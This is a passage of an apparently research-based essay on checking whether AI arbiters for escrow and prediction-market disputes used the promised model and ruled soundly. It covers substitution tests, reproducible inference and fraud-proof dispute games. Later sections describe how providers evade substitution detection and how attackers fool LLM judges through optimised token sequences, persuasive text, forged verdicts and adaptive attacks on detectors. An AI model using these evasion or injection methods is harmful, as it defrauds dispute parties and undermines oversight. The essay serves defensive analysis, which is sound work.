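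A tester can instead compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible first tokens of its answer. The test costs about 14 cents per service per year. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. Of four companies they asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details.

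Most services don't reveal these probabilities; in the same study, only 23% of those reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, did. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found a way to detect changes to a model from its text alone. They look for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost equally likely. With the model's randomness set to its minimum, even a tiny change in the weights can make one of the two tokens stop appearing. They found such prompts for most of the services they tested, and the method works on closed models.

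For an arbiter, this is probably the most practical of the tests. The client and the contractor could start monitoring on the day they sign and agree that any change detected before the ruling sends the case to a human jury. But monitoring can't distinguish a new graphics processor from a new system prompt, so cases might often go to the jury unnecessarily. It also detects only changes, so it would miss a provider that had been running the wrong model since the first day.

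### How a provider can avoid detection

The tests work best against a provider that always substitutes another model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a large Llama model and a compressed version of it. When one answer in five came from the compressed version, Gao's test flagged the mixture about as rarely as it would flag an honest service. A provider could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, or stop revealing probabilities. Cai and colleagues concluded that no purely software-based test available to users was reliable against a determined provider.

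Later tests are better at detecting when a provider sends only some requests to another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tests a service by requesting random digits or strings, because models differ in which ones they tend to produce. When 30% of requests went to another model, the test detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, for pairs of models whose outputs differed enough. It requires a trusted service for comparison but no access to weights. The number of requests needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of substitutions. Requests for random digits look nothing like disputes, so a provider should be able to treat them differently with little effort.

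*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary prompts instead. Its method runs the claimed model to calculate how improbable each answer received from the service is. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for this shift and flags the service if too many answers still look improbable. With 200 requests, a tenth of which went to another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. It wrongly flagged ordinary honest services at most 6.9% of the time. Gao's test, adapted to allow for the same range of honest settings, detected nothing in the conditions where the paper compared the two.

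The method did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one condition it succeeded at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the requests went to the older release. The Lemon experiment suggests that such a swap can change who wins. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed arbiter.

Even with access to the model's weights, the check could not catch one isolated false ruling. To avoid accusing honest providers, it tolerates between five and eight improbable answers in every 200, depending on the model and the type of request. A provider that substituted a false ruling in one dispute would add at most one improbable answer.

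An auditor may also need the provider's permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking in their terms of service or prohibit competing uses in language that could cover benchmarking. The parties to an escrow could agree on a monthly audit that the provider's terms don't allow.

### What random audits can and cannot catch

Suppose an auditor could always tell which model had produced a ruling. If the provider substitutes another model in a fraction *f* of disputes, and the auditor checks *n* disputes chosen at random, each check finds no substitution with probability 1 − *f*. The auditor therefore catches at least one substitution with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

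| Share of disputes with a substitute model | Chance that 300 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

Random audits work well against a provider that substitutes a cheaper model to save money, because the savings depend on doing it often. But someone who wants to steal from an escrow or a prediction market needs to cheat only once. If a provider had cheated in one of Polymarket's more than 1,150 disputes in early 2026, 300 random checks would have had at most a 26% chance of including that dispute.

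The statistical tests described above need many answers from a service, but a dispute normally produces one ruling. The auditor therefore has no way to check a particular dispute, and can't solve the problem by checking the most valuable disputes instead of a random sample. With a perfect test for single rulings, that approach would solve most of the problem, since the auditor could check every dispute worth more than, say, $10,000.

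False alarms make this worse. If a test for single rulings wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, 300 checks would produce about three false accusations. At a substitution rate of 0.01%, the same checks would include only 0.03 real substitutions on average, so about 99 out of 100 accusations would be wrong.

The losing side can check a ruling fairly cheaply by sending the same evidence bundle again. Suppose the arbiter ruled for the client, but on 100 further runs it rules for the contractor 97 times. Either the first ruling was a chance result that occurs about three times in 100, or something else caused it. This is reasonable grounds for an appeal, and the parties could avoid the question by agreeing at the start to accept the majority ruling from many runs. The check fails if an employee has told the system to favour the client whenever this bundle appears, because all the runs will then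 agree. It is also of little use in a close case, where a model that nobody has tampered with might split 60 to 40.

### Proving what the server sent

Whoever carries the ruling from the provider's service to the smart contract could alter it on the way. The simplest protection is for the provider to digitally sign the prompt, the evidence bundle, the model's name and the ruling. The provider couldn't later deny having sent that ruling under that name, so the signature would be valuable evidence if a former employee revealed that the provider had substituted another model. But the provider has to offer such signatures, and a signature would be valid even if the model name were false.

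A web-session proof doesn't need the provider's help. Ordinary secure web connections use a protocol called TLS, in which the server proves its identity at the start and both sides then protect their messages with shared secret keys. The contractor can be confident that a ruling came from the provider's server, but can't convince the client by showing a saved copy, because the contractor also has the keys and could have made the copy up.

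TLSNotary and DECO, two systems of the kind often called zkTLS, guard against forged replies by involving a third party, or notary, during the session. The contractor and the notary each hold only part of the secret needed to authenticate messages, and together they run the contractor's side of the connection. The contractor must commit to the server's reply before learning enough to forge one. Afterwards the contractor can reveal the prompt and the ruling while hiding other parts of the session, such as the account password. The notary can sign a statement of the result for the smart contract to check.

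If the contractor and the notary collude, they can fabricate the session, so the parties have to trust the notary or use several. A session proof also shows only that the server sent this ruling, not that it was the only one. If the arbiter would rule for the contractor 20% of the time on a given bundle, a contractor who privately opens ten sessions has an 89% chance of getting at least one favourable ruling with a genuine proof. The parties therefore have to agree in advance on who opens the session, and the notary has to refuse a second one for the same dispute.

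Session proofs and signatures cover only what passes between the user and the server. If the provider runs an older model under the newer one's name, or adds a hidden instruction to the prompt, the proof will still be valid. To prove which weights produced the ruling, the provider would have to run the model on trusted hardware or supply a zero-knowledge proof of the computation.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less demanding method, although the provider still has to cooperate. Some services return a short summary of the model's reasoning along with the answer. An auditor uses a secret key to assign each model its own set of words, and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use those words slightly more often. The auditor can later count those words in a summary to judge whether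 the summary fits the claimed model.

Unlike the substitution tests, this gives some evidence about an individual ruling. But the evidence is only about the summary, and a provider that generates summaries separately could use the right model for the summary and a different one for the ruling. The researchers acknowledge this and say that linking the summary to the answer would take further measures.

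### Which meanings of "verify" each method reaches

The table compares each method against the four meanings of "verify": identity (which weights were used), execution (how they produced the ruling), provenance (how they were trained) and soundness (how good the ruling is). The last row covers trial runs on old disputes, as in the Lemon experiment.

| Method | Identity | Execution | Provenance | Soundness |
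|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution test | Partly, over many requests and only with a trustworthy reference | No | No | No |
| Monitoring for changes | Only whether the service has changed since monitoring began | No | No | No |
| Signed response | Only the name the provider gives, which it can't later deny | Only the input and the ruling, not the computation between them | No | No |
| Web-session proof | Only the name the server sent | Only the input and the ruling, not the computation between them | No | No |
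| Watermarked summary | Partly, for the model that wrote the summary | No, unless the provider links the summary to the ruling | No | No |
| Trial runs on old disputes | No | No | No | Partly: they show leanings and common errors, but not a well-hidden backdoor |

Buterin's first premise is too strong if it means that outsiders can learn nothing about a closed model. It is correct about the individual ruling that determines the payment, because no method in the table shows that the agreed weights produced that ruling. Only trial runs test whether the arbiter decides well, and they don't require the weights. The client and the contractor could both use them before signing, although the contractor could also use them to learn which kinds of statement tend to win.

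## Checking an open-weight model by running it again

If the arbiter is an open-weight model, the losing side can run the agreed weights on the same prompt and evidence bundle and see whether they produce the same ruling. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model. Unlike a substitution test, rerunning the model checks the specific ruling that released the money. The check is harder because models often give different outputs for the same input.

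### Why the same input can give different outputs

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a score for every possible next token and usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score (greedy decoding). The parties can also keep the randomness but fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. They then have to stop the operator from choosing the seed. Otherwise, an operator who had read the evidence could try different seeds until the arbiter ruled the way the operator wanted, and every re-run with that seed would confirm the ruling.

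The rest of the variation comes from rounding. A processor stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

- If it starts with the large number, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100.4 again, so the total is 100.
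- If it starts with the small numbers, 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Then 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Each number inside the model is the sum of thousands of products. A graphics processor splits this sum into parts and works on them at the same time, usually holding the running total more precisely than BF16 does.

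How the processor splits its sums depends partly on the type of chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, used software to search for the fastest way to multiply matrices of nine sizes on three types of Nvidia processor. The software chose the same method on all three processors for only three of the sizes. Servers also process several users' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the processor splits its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. A ruling could therefore change with the number of other requests in the batch.

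These effects are large enough to matter. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs when given the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, also with greedy decoding. According to Cooper and colleagues, accuracy on a mathematics contest varied by up to 9% across those combinations, and the outputs of models that reason at length diverged within about 100 tokens on nearly every problem.

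The same prompt can reach the model as different text on different days. For example, the Llama 3.2 prompt template inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests before and after midnight, the date change alone made outputs differ on up to 37.6% of prompts. A client who re-ran Monday's ruling on Tuesday could get a different result for the same reason and wrongly accuse an honest operator. The commitment should therefore cover the exact text that reaches the model, including anything the template adds.

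### How one token can change a ruling

A rounding difference changes the output only when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose the arbiter in the $50,000 escrow has written that the import failures "were", and the next word is "minor" with a probability of 41.2% or "serious" with 41.1%. "Minor" wins on the operator's processor, but the client's processor adds the numbers in a different order, which puts "serious" slightly ahead. Each new word depends on the words before it, so the two runs then produce different arguments, and one may end with payment to the contractor and the other with a refund.

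*MarginGate* (2026) measured how often changing only the batch size flips a token. In a small Llama model with a billion weights, between 0.36% and 0.59% of tokens flipped, counting only positions where the two outputs had not already diverged. If that rate held throughout a 300-token ruling, the chance of at least one flip would be between 66% and 83%. Most flips would be harmless, such as "but" in place of "however". But many disputes that reach an arbiter are close, and in those the word that names the winner may be nearly tied with an alternative.

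Rounding differences can change a model's output between runs even with greedy decoding, though *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that people who use language models as judges often assume it repeats exactly. Without a further safeguard, a mismatch between the original output and the rerun doesn't prove cheating, because a dishonest operator can blame it on rounding. Developers have tried either to make every run identical or to calculate how much difference rounding alone can cause.

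### Making every run identical

EigenAI's developers list judging prediction markets among the service's uses. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service makes runs repeat exactly. Everyone who runs or checks a request must use the same type of graphics processor and the same software versions. The developers rewrote the main calculations so that additions always happen in the same order, whatever the batch size. Each request also specifies the seed, the rules for choosing tokens, and fingerprints of any documents the prompt refers to.

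To test this, the team ran 1,000 prompts on two separate machines with Nvidia H100 processors. For each run, they took a fingerprint of the prompt, the output and the scores behind every token. All 10,000 runs matched, and the whole system was only about 1.8% slower than normal. Varying the batch size by 20% made no difference, although batch sizes on a busy server can vary far more. The one unexpected source of variation was faulty memory, so the team now requires error-correcting memory.

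If those runs were a fair sample, the true rate of mismatches is probably below 0.03%. However, the sample covered only two machines, both run by the people who had built the system. None of the fingerprints matched between an H100 and the older A100. The two chips may still have produced the same rulings, because a difference in the last digit of one score is enough to change the fingerprint. But the client would need the same kind of chip as the operator to check a ruling this way, and the parties would have to name that chip in their agreement.

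Gensyn's approach is meant to work across different chips. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of the additions within each sum when a processor multiplies two matrices. Each number in the result is a separate sum, so the processor can still work on many sums at once, but the fixed order wastes some of its capacity. Running a Llama model with 8 billion weights took 98% longer than usual on an A100, and a smaller Llama took 218% longer on a cheaper processor. The library as described needs 32-bit arithmetic and a model that fits on one processor, which excludes the largest open-weight models.

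Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes an arbiter that builds on this work by combining reproducible operators with the dispute procedure covered below. In its first application, AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem while the evidence appears piece by piece, and early correct bets pay more. Judge then decides the answer. The announcement reports no test comparable to EigenAI's 10,000 runs. It also says that part of the software is a proprietary compiler, so anyone checking a ruling has to trust Gensyn's code. A poster on the operators by Gensyn and New York University won a prize at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (2026).

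Reproducing a model's output on a different type of processor may become faster. Cooper and colleagues wrote replacement routines for the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, and got identical results on three types of processor. Their system ran between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier method, which made mismatches rare but didn't eliminate them. They left other parts of the model unchanged, so their system doesn't yet guarantee that a complete ruling will match across processors.

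A perfect match would still prove only that the model was run as claimed. Gensyn's *Introducing REE*, which describes the company's system for issuing receipts that others can re-run, warns that a receipt "is not a lie detector" and does not show that the model is correct. Exact reproducibility also helps attackers, who can test inputs on a private copy and be sure that the live arbiter will react the same way.

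### Accepting small differences

The other remedy lets operators use ordinary hardware and accepts an output that is close enough. Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR requires the operator and the checker to share a seed, so that both add the same random numbers to the model's scores. The checker doesn't have to write the ruling again. It feeds the finished text into the model in one pass, which is several times faster, and sees which token it would have chosen at each position. If its choice matches the operator's, the difference is zero. If not, the difference is the gap between the two tokens' scores:

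difference = (score + noise of the checker's token) − (score + noise of the operator's token)

A near tie gives a small number, and a token that the model would hardly ever have chosen gives a large one. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When the differences were averaged over 300 tokens, about the length of a short written ruling, a randomly chosen sample from an operator using a compressed 4-bit copy of the model scored worse than a randomly chosen honest sample more than 99.9% of the time. The method needed more tokens when the two sides used different chips.

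Rerunning an open-weight model is a much stronger check than any available for a closed model, but it is better at detecting a cheaper substitute model than a manipulated ruling. If 2% of tokens can differ between honest runs, a 300-token ruling has about six positions where the operator could plausibly have written something else. A dishonest operator could choose whichever token helped the contractor at each one. The average would barely move, and in a close case one of those choices might be enough to change the outcome.

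In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) instead set limits on each operation inside the model. They ran models on four types of processor, recorded how far the results of each operation differed, and tripled those differences as a safety margin. None of 1,000 honest runs would have given grounds for a challenge. The researchers then posed as a dishonest operator and tried to make the model choose a different token by slightly changing the results of many operations at once, always within the limits, but they never succeeded. They also tested theoretical limits on rounding error, which need no measurements but are far looser. Even with the tighter of two ways of calculating those limits, up to 2.4% of the attacks on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model worked.

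The zero success rate may not hold for a close dispute. The attacks targeted tokens picked at random from the model's whole vocabulary, most of which had almost no chance of winning to begin with. On the Qwen model, failed attacks on the group of targets closest to winning still narrowed the gap in scores by an average of 0.77, or about 4%. If an arbiter favours the contractor over the client by 60% to 40%, the gap between those two words is only about 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 60/40). The same changes to the model's calculations might therefore reverse that ruling without breaking any limit. The parties could guard against this by agreeing that a ruling with a small gap doesn't count and that the case goes to a human jury.

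### Narrowing a disagreement to one operation

Suppose the operator and the client have both run the arbiter and each insists that the other's result is wrong. A smart contract can't run a language model to find out, because every computer that maintains the blockchain would have to repeat billions of calculations. It can check one small calculation, though, and that turns out to be enough. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, describe a procedure that would work like this in the escrow:

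1. The operator runs the arbiter, posts the ruling and deposits a bond. As in UMA's system, the ruling stands unless somebody objects during a challenge period.
2. The client runs the arbiter too, gets a different result, and challenges the ruling with a bond of the client's own.
3. Both sides can reproduce the state of the computation after every operation. They agree on the starting state, which consists of the weights, the prompt and the evidence bundle, but not on the final one. The client posts a fingerprint of the state at the halfway point.
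4. If the operator agrees with that fingerprint, the first disputed operation must be in the second half. If not, it is in the first half. They split that half in two and continue until one operation is left. A million operations take about 20 rounds, and a billion take about 30.
5. The smart contract carries out the remaining operation, starting from the state that both sides accepted.
6. Whoever gave the wrong result for it loses the bond, and a successful challenger receives a reward.

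Each fingerprint comes from a Merkle tree, which combines the fingerprints of many small pieces into one. The parties can therefore prove which inputs the disputed operation used without uploading the whole model.

The smart contract can only check very simple instructions. A simulated computer that works entirely in such instructions would run a language model slowly, and the one in opML can address only 4 gigabytes of memory, while the 7-billion-weight model that Conway and colleagues used takes up about 26. The search therefore has two stages. The parties first find the disputed large operation, such as one matrix multiplication, using ordinary processors. They then break only that operation into simple instructions and search again. To make the results match exactly, opML also replaces the usual arithmetic with fixed-point arithmetic, which slightly reduces accuracy. The parties would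 need to test and commit to the converted model, because it might decide a close case differently from the original.

Verde follows the same principle with fewer exchanges. Each side sends the referee a list of fingerprints, one for every operation in the disputed stretch, and the referee looks for the first one that differs. Often the referee can decide without doing any arithmetic. It can identify a wrong operation by comparing it with the agreed model, and it can settle a disagreement about an input by tracing the input back to the weights or to an earlier result that both sides accepted. The referee has to compute the operation itself only when the two sides agree on everything except its output. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

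In Verde the referee can be the customer who ordered the computation. That wouldn't work in the escrow, where both customers have an interest in the outcome. A smart contract would be a neutral referee, but Ethereum has no built-in support for the type of arithmetic Verde uses, and Arun and colleagues left the smart-contract version for future work.

Both procedures are designed so that one honest participant can defeat any number of dishonest ones. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten checkers has an even chance of being dishonest, at least one will be honest 99.9% of the time. This assumes that the checkers are independent, which they would not be if one company ran several of them. Dishonest challengers can also delay payment. If nine of them objected to a correct ruling one after another, and each game took a day, the contractor would wait nine days for the money, though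 each challenger would lose a bond.

### Letting a committee decide

EigenAI uses a committee vote in place of opML's check of a single operation. If somebody challenges a ruling, the system draws a committee of people who have staked money. Each member runs the request again in a trusted execution environment and votes on whether the output matches. Alves and colleagues write that a single honest re-run is enough to detect fraud. But detection alone doesn't reverse the ruling, and their security argument assumes that honest members hold at least two-thirds of the stake. Under their rule, an operator keeps the bond only if two-thirds of the committee confirm the output, so slightly more than a third could make an honest operator lose it by voting falsely.

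These members vote on whether a computation matches, which has one correct answer, while UMA's voters have to judge questions such as whether a jacket and trousers make a suit. This makes a false vote easier to expose, because anyone with the right processor and access to the request can repeat the computation. A large enough group of dishonest members can still win the vote.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to limit this risk with random committees and an appeal. A public random draw chooses one participant to run the model and several to check it. The checkers process the finished output in a single pass, as Karvonen and colleagues' checker does, so checking takes about 1% as much computation as running the model. That figure applies to short questions with long answers. A dispute may have a hundred pages of evidence and a one-paragraph ruling, and the checkers would save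 much less because they have to process all the evidence too.

To stop checkers from approving everything without doing the work, the system makes each of them commit to the numbers calculated inside the model. It then picks some of those numbers at random and requires the checkers to reveal them. It allows small differences in the numbers because the participants use different hardware. With the chosen limits on those differences, it caught 99.85% of faulty computations in the researchers' tests and wrongly rejected 1.9% of honest ones.

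If 30% of all checkers are dishonest, about 16% of five-member committees will have a dishonest majority. An operator who loses the first vote can therefore appeal once to a larger committee. By the paper's formula, a committee of 59 would give the correct answer at least 99% of the time. In the paper's example, an operator who accepts a rejection loses 2 units, while one who appeals ends up with a net gain of 6 after winning or a net loss of 10 after losing. Appealing is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above one-half, since at one-half the expected result is 6 × ½ − 10 × ½ = −2, the same as accepting the rejection. As long as most checkers in the whole system are honest, appealing should therefore be worthwhile only for honest operators.

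If most checkers are dishonest, the appeal reaches the wrong result. opML needs only one honest challenger, because the smart contract decides the last step itself. Wang and colleagues accept the stronger assumption to get a quick decision without a long exchange between two parties. Their appeal mainly protects the operator. If a captured committee approved a false ruling, the client would need one of the checkers to object.

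### Why some fraud always pays

All these systems need somebody to run the model again, which costs money and usually reveals nothing wrong. Suppose a provider gains *G* from a false ruling if nobody checks it, but loses a bond *B* if somebody does. A checker pays *c* to re-run the arbiter and earns *R* for exposing fraud.

The provider would always cheat if the checker never checked, but checking every time would waste money because the provider would then never cheat. The only stable outcome is for the provider to cheat at random and the checker to check at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing strategy.

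Let *p* be the probability of a check. The provider has nothing to gain or lose by cheating when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

(1 − *p*)*G* = *pB*, so *p* = *G*/(*G* + *B*)

Let *q* be the probability of fraud. The checker has nothing to gain or lose by checking when the expected reward equals the cost:

*qR* = *c*, so *q* = *c*/*R*

In the escrow, suppose *G* is the full $50,000, the bond is $10,000, a re-run costs $5 and the reward is half the bond. Checks would then happen 83% of the time, and one ruling in 1,000 would be fraudulent. With UMA's typical bond of $750 and a gain of $1 million, the checking rate would have to exceed 99.9%.

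Surprisingly, the amount of fraud doesn't depend directly on *G* or *B*. A larger bond on its own leads the checker to run fewer checks and leaves the amount of fraud unchanged. It reduces fraud only if the reward also rises, for example because the reward is a fixed share of the bond. The reward can't safely be the whole bond, because a provider about to be caught could use a second account to report the fraud first and recover the bond. Since *c* is never zero and *R* is never infinite, fraud never disappears.

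Alves and colleagues use the same reasoning about the provider to argue that cheating on EigenAI is unprofitable at "any reasonable challenge probability". Their formula gives *G*/(*G* + *B*) as the minimum probability, although a caption in the paper gives *G*/*B*. But the designers can't assume a probability of challenge, because it depends on whether people find checking worthwhile, and people have less reason to check when the system appears more honest.

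False alarms cause the same problem here as in random audits of a closed model. If one ruling in 1,000 is fraudulent and the false-alarm rate is 1.9%, as in VeriLLM, checking every ruling would flag about 19 honest operators for each dishonest one. A system that tolerates small differences should therefore not take an operator's bond after a single failed check. Avoiding these false alarms is a strong reason to require exact reproducibility where it is practical.

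Conway and colleagues propose an "attention challenge" to keep checkers alert. Before revealing a result, the operator publishes a fingerprint of it. Each checker combines the result with their own account address and calculates a fingerprint of the combination. Those whose fingerprint falls below a certain value must respond. Checkers can't tell whether they must respond without knowing the result, and they pay a penalty if they wrongly stay silent. Checking is always worthwhile if the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to respond is greater than the cost of the computation. In the paper's example, a computation costs a tenth of a cent, the chance is 0.1% and the penalty is $1, so checking exactly breaks even.

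An arbiter's "result" would have to include much more than the ruling. If the result could only be "pay the contractor" or "refund the client", a checker could calculate both fingerprints without running the model. Checkers could also defeat the scheme by having one of them run the model and share the result with the others.

Disputes suit this kind of checking better than most uses of AI do, because one party has just lost money and wants to know why. Conway and colleagues include this motive in their version of the calculation. If the checker would lose *L* from undetected fraud, the equilibrium rate of fraud falls to *c*/(*R* + *L*). With the figures above, the client has $50,000 at stake as well as the $5,000 reward, so a $5 check is worth making if the chance of fraud is above about one in 11,000. For a stranger who only wants the reward, the threshold is one in 1,000.

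This works less well for small claims. A customer with a $60 complaint and no prospect of a reward would pay $5 for a check only if the chance of fraud were above one in 12. Traders who lose on a prediction market may each leave the checking to someone else, but the largest loser will often have enough at stake to do it alone.

The losing party also needs the hardware and evidence to check the ruling. A large open-weight model may require several data-centre processors, which would have to be of the kind EigenAI's rules specify. The client would also need the complete evidence bundle, including the contractor's statement, before the challenge period ended. If the operator could withhold any part of it, the client would be unable to check the ruling despite having the strongest reason to do so.

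## How public weights let an attacker prepare a submission in private

Public weights let the client re-run the model to check a ruling, but they also let the contractor test statements in private until one wins. Buterin's third and fourth premises describe this offline attack. How serious it is depends on how easily a search finds a winning statement, what the search costs, and whether keeping the weights secret would prevent it.

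### What a private copy adds

A live arbiter rules once per dispute, but a contractor with a private copy can get as many rulings as they can pay for, and nobody else learns how many attempts failed. The contractor can also see the probability of each possible verdict. Suppose the first draft of their statement gives "pay the contractor" a 20% chance, and rewording a paragraph raises this to 24%. Both drafts lose, so the most likely verdict alone wouldn't reveal the improvement. With the probabilities, the contractor knows to keep the new paragraph and work on the next one.

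With the weights, the contractor can also calculate gradients, which show how much a slight change to each part of the input would change an output, such as the probability of a verdict. Developers use gradients to adjust a model's weights in training, but an attacker can use them to adjust the text. Suppose the contractor is willing to alter 20 tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000. There are about 640,000 ways to replace one of the 20. Testing them all would take a separate run for each, but a single gradient calculation gives a rough ranking, so the contractor can test only the most promising.

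The ranking is rough because the attacker can't change a token slightly and has to swap it for a different one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that this makes gradients less effective on text than on images, and that attacks written by hand still work better than automated ones. Gradient searches also tend to produce gibberish, which would look odd in a contractor's statement. The contractor therefore probably gains more from unlimited private trials than from the gradients.

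### An early attack on a model used as a judge

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, built an attack called JudgeDeceiver for models that read a question and several answers and pick the best. The attacker controls one bad answer and adds a short sequence of tokens to it, written δ. A program then searches for the δ that minimises

total(δ) = α*A*(δ) + β*B*(δ) + λ*C*(δ)

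*A* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge writes a sentence declaring the bad answer the winner. It is zero if the judge is certain to write that sentence and grows as the sentence becomes less likely. *B* is the same quantity for the single token that names the winner. *C* is the perplexity of δ, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. *C* is included because some defences reject text that looks like random characters. The attacker chooses α, β and λ to set how much each part counts.

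The attacker doesn't know the competing answers, so Shi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write stand-ins and searched for a sequence that made the judge choose the bad answer over them, wherever it appeared in the list. The contractor wouldn't know the other side's statement either if both sides had to commit to their statements before reading each other's.

The researchers tested the attack on 20 hand-picked questions and two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and OpenChat-3.5, with a separate 20-token sequence for each question. Against answers written by other models, the bad answer won 88% to 93% of the time. It won roughly 30% to 40% of the time with a general-purpose gradient search and 10% to 20% with a handwritten sentence of self-praise. The attack worked less well when conditions differed from those the attacker had prepared for. In one test, a sequence built for a choice among four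 answers succeeded 98% of the time with four but 79% with five. Sealed statements would therefore give the client some protection, mainly if the client's statement was unlike any the contractor had practised against.

Both models are now very old, and picking the best of several chatbot answers is easier than interpreting a contract, as an arbiter must. The experiment shows that the method works, but it is weak evidence of how often it would work on a current model.

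### Whether newer models resist better

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested 15 attacks on a range of judges, including GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120B. Averaged over seven attacks, the score of a deliberately bad answer rose 83% of the time with GPT-5, 92% with gpt-oss-120B and 71% with the older GPT-4o. These figures overstate the judges' weakness because any net rise counts, however small. Adjusted for changes in the answer's actual quality, the average rise was about 1.2 points out of ten for GPT-5 and 2.6 for gpt-oss-120B. A rise of that size would reverse only a fairly close ruling, though many disputes are close.

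In the same study, judges also had to choose between the bad answer and a correct one, which is more like a dispute. Under the strongest attack, which combined several simple tricks, four judges failed to pick the correct translation 51% of the time, including mistakes they would have made without an attack. Across three attacks, the judges failed about 70% of the time on summaries, but only 28% to 31% on logic, mathematics and factual recall, where the criteria are clearer. Deciding whether a program imports price lists "reliably" seems more like judging a summary than checking a calculation.

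An attacker may be able to use ordinary persuasive language instead of strange text. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive language raised judges' scores for wrong solutions to mathematics problems by up to 8% on average. Larger models were not much better at resisting it, and prompts designed to counter the effect didn't remove it.

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most recent models in these experiments: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, three GLM models, two small safety classifiers, and Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns probabilities for answers fixed in advance instead of writing text. When the task was to block harmful requests, direct commands and self-justifying statements got at most 6% of blocked requests past any of the systems. An automated search that adapted to the judge's responses succeeded more often, on 11 of 50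 requests with GPT-6 Astra and 5 of 50 with Jev, though the difference between those two models could be chance.

Jev was much weaker on phishing emails, where a judge has to weigh the sender, the links and the tone together. Forged verdicts had never worked on harmful requests, but they got Jev to pass 19% to 29% of the phishing emails it had flagged before. A contractor could try something similar by including a fake report from an independent code reviewer in a submission.

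Newer models seem much better at ignoring a crude command, but the evidence doesn't show that they reliably withstand a search for inputs that fool them. Li, Huang and colleagues also accessed the GPT and GLM models through a commercial relay, so, as with any reseller, some results may not come from the model named.

### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 of the many defences that developers have proposed to protect models from hostile text. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed its attacks around each defence instead of reusing a fixed list. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

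Two of the defences add markers or reminders to keep the model on its original task. They let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. A model trained to resist hidden instructions let through 2% of the standard attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. The team also ran a contest with over 500 human participants, who between them broke every defence they faced. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

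A separate program that screens statements for signs of an attack has the same problem. The attacker can add the detector's output to the total they minimise, much as JudgeDeceiver adds perplexity, and search for text that fools both the arbiter and the detector. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found that such attacks drive detection rates close to zero, and that harmless text resembling an attack sets off false alarms. In a dispute, a false alarm could exclude an honest party's statement. Cleaning the input can also harm honest parties. The most effective method that Li, Xu and colleagues tried, which splits words into unusual pieces, cut attack success to 17% but badly distorted the judges' scores for honest answers.

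These experiments mostly concern harmful requests and hijacked assistants, not disputes, but they are still a good reason to distrust a claim that an arbiter is secure because it resisted a published list of attacks.

### What the search costs in the escrow

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose one candidate statement in 100,000 would make the arbiter wrongly award the $50,000 to the contractor, and the contractor can't tell which without testing them. On a private copy at $0.01 a trial, the search costs about $1,000 on average. If the contractor could only test statements on the live arbiter, and lost a $500 bond for each failure, the same search would cost about $50 million.

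| Where the contractor searches | Cost of a failed attempt | Average cost at one success in 100,000 | Lowest success rate at which a $50,000 prize covers the search |
|---|---|---|---|
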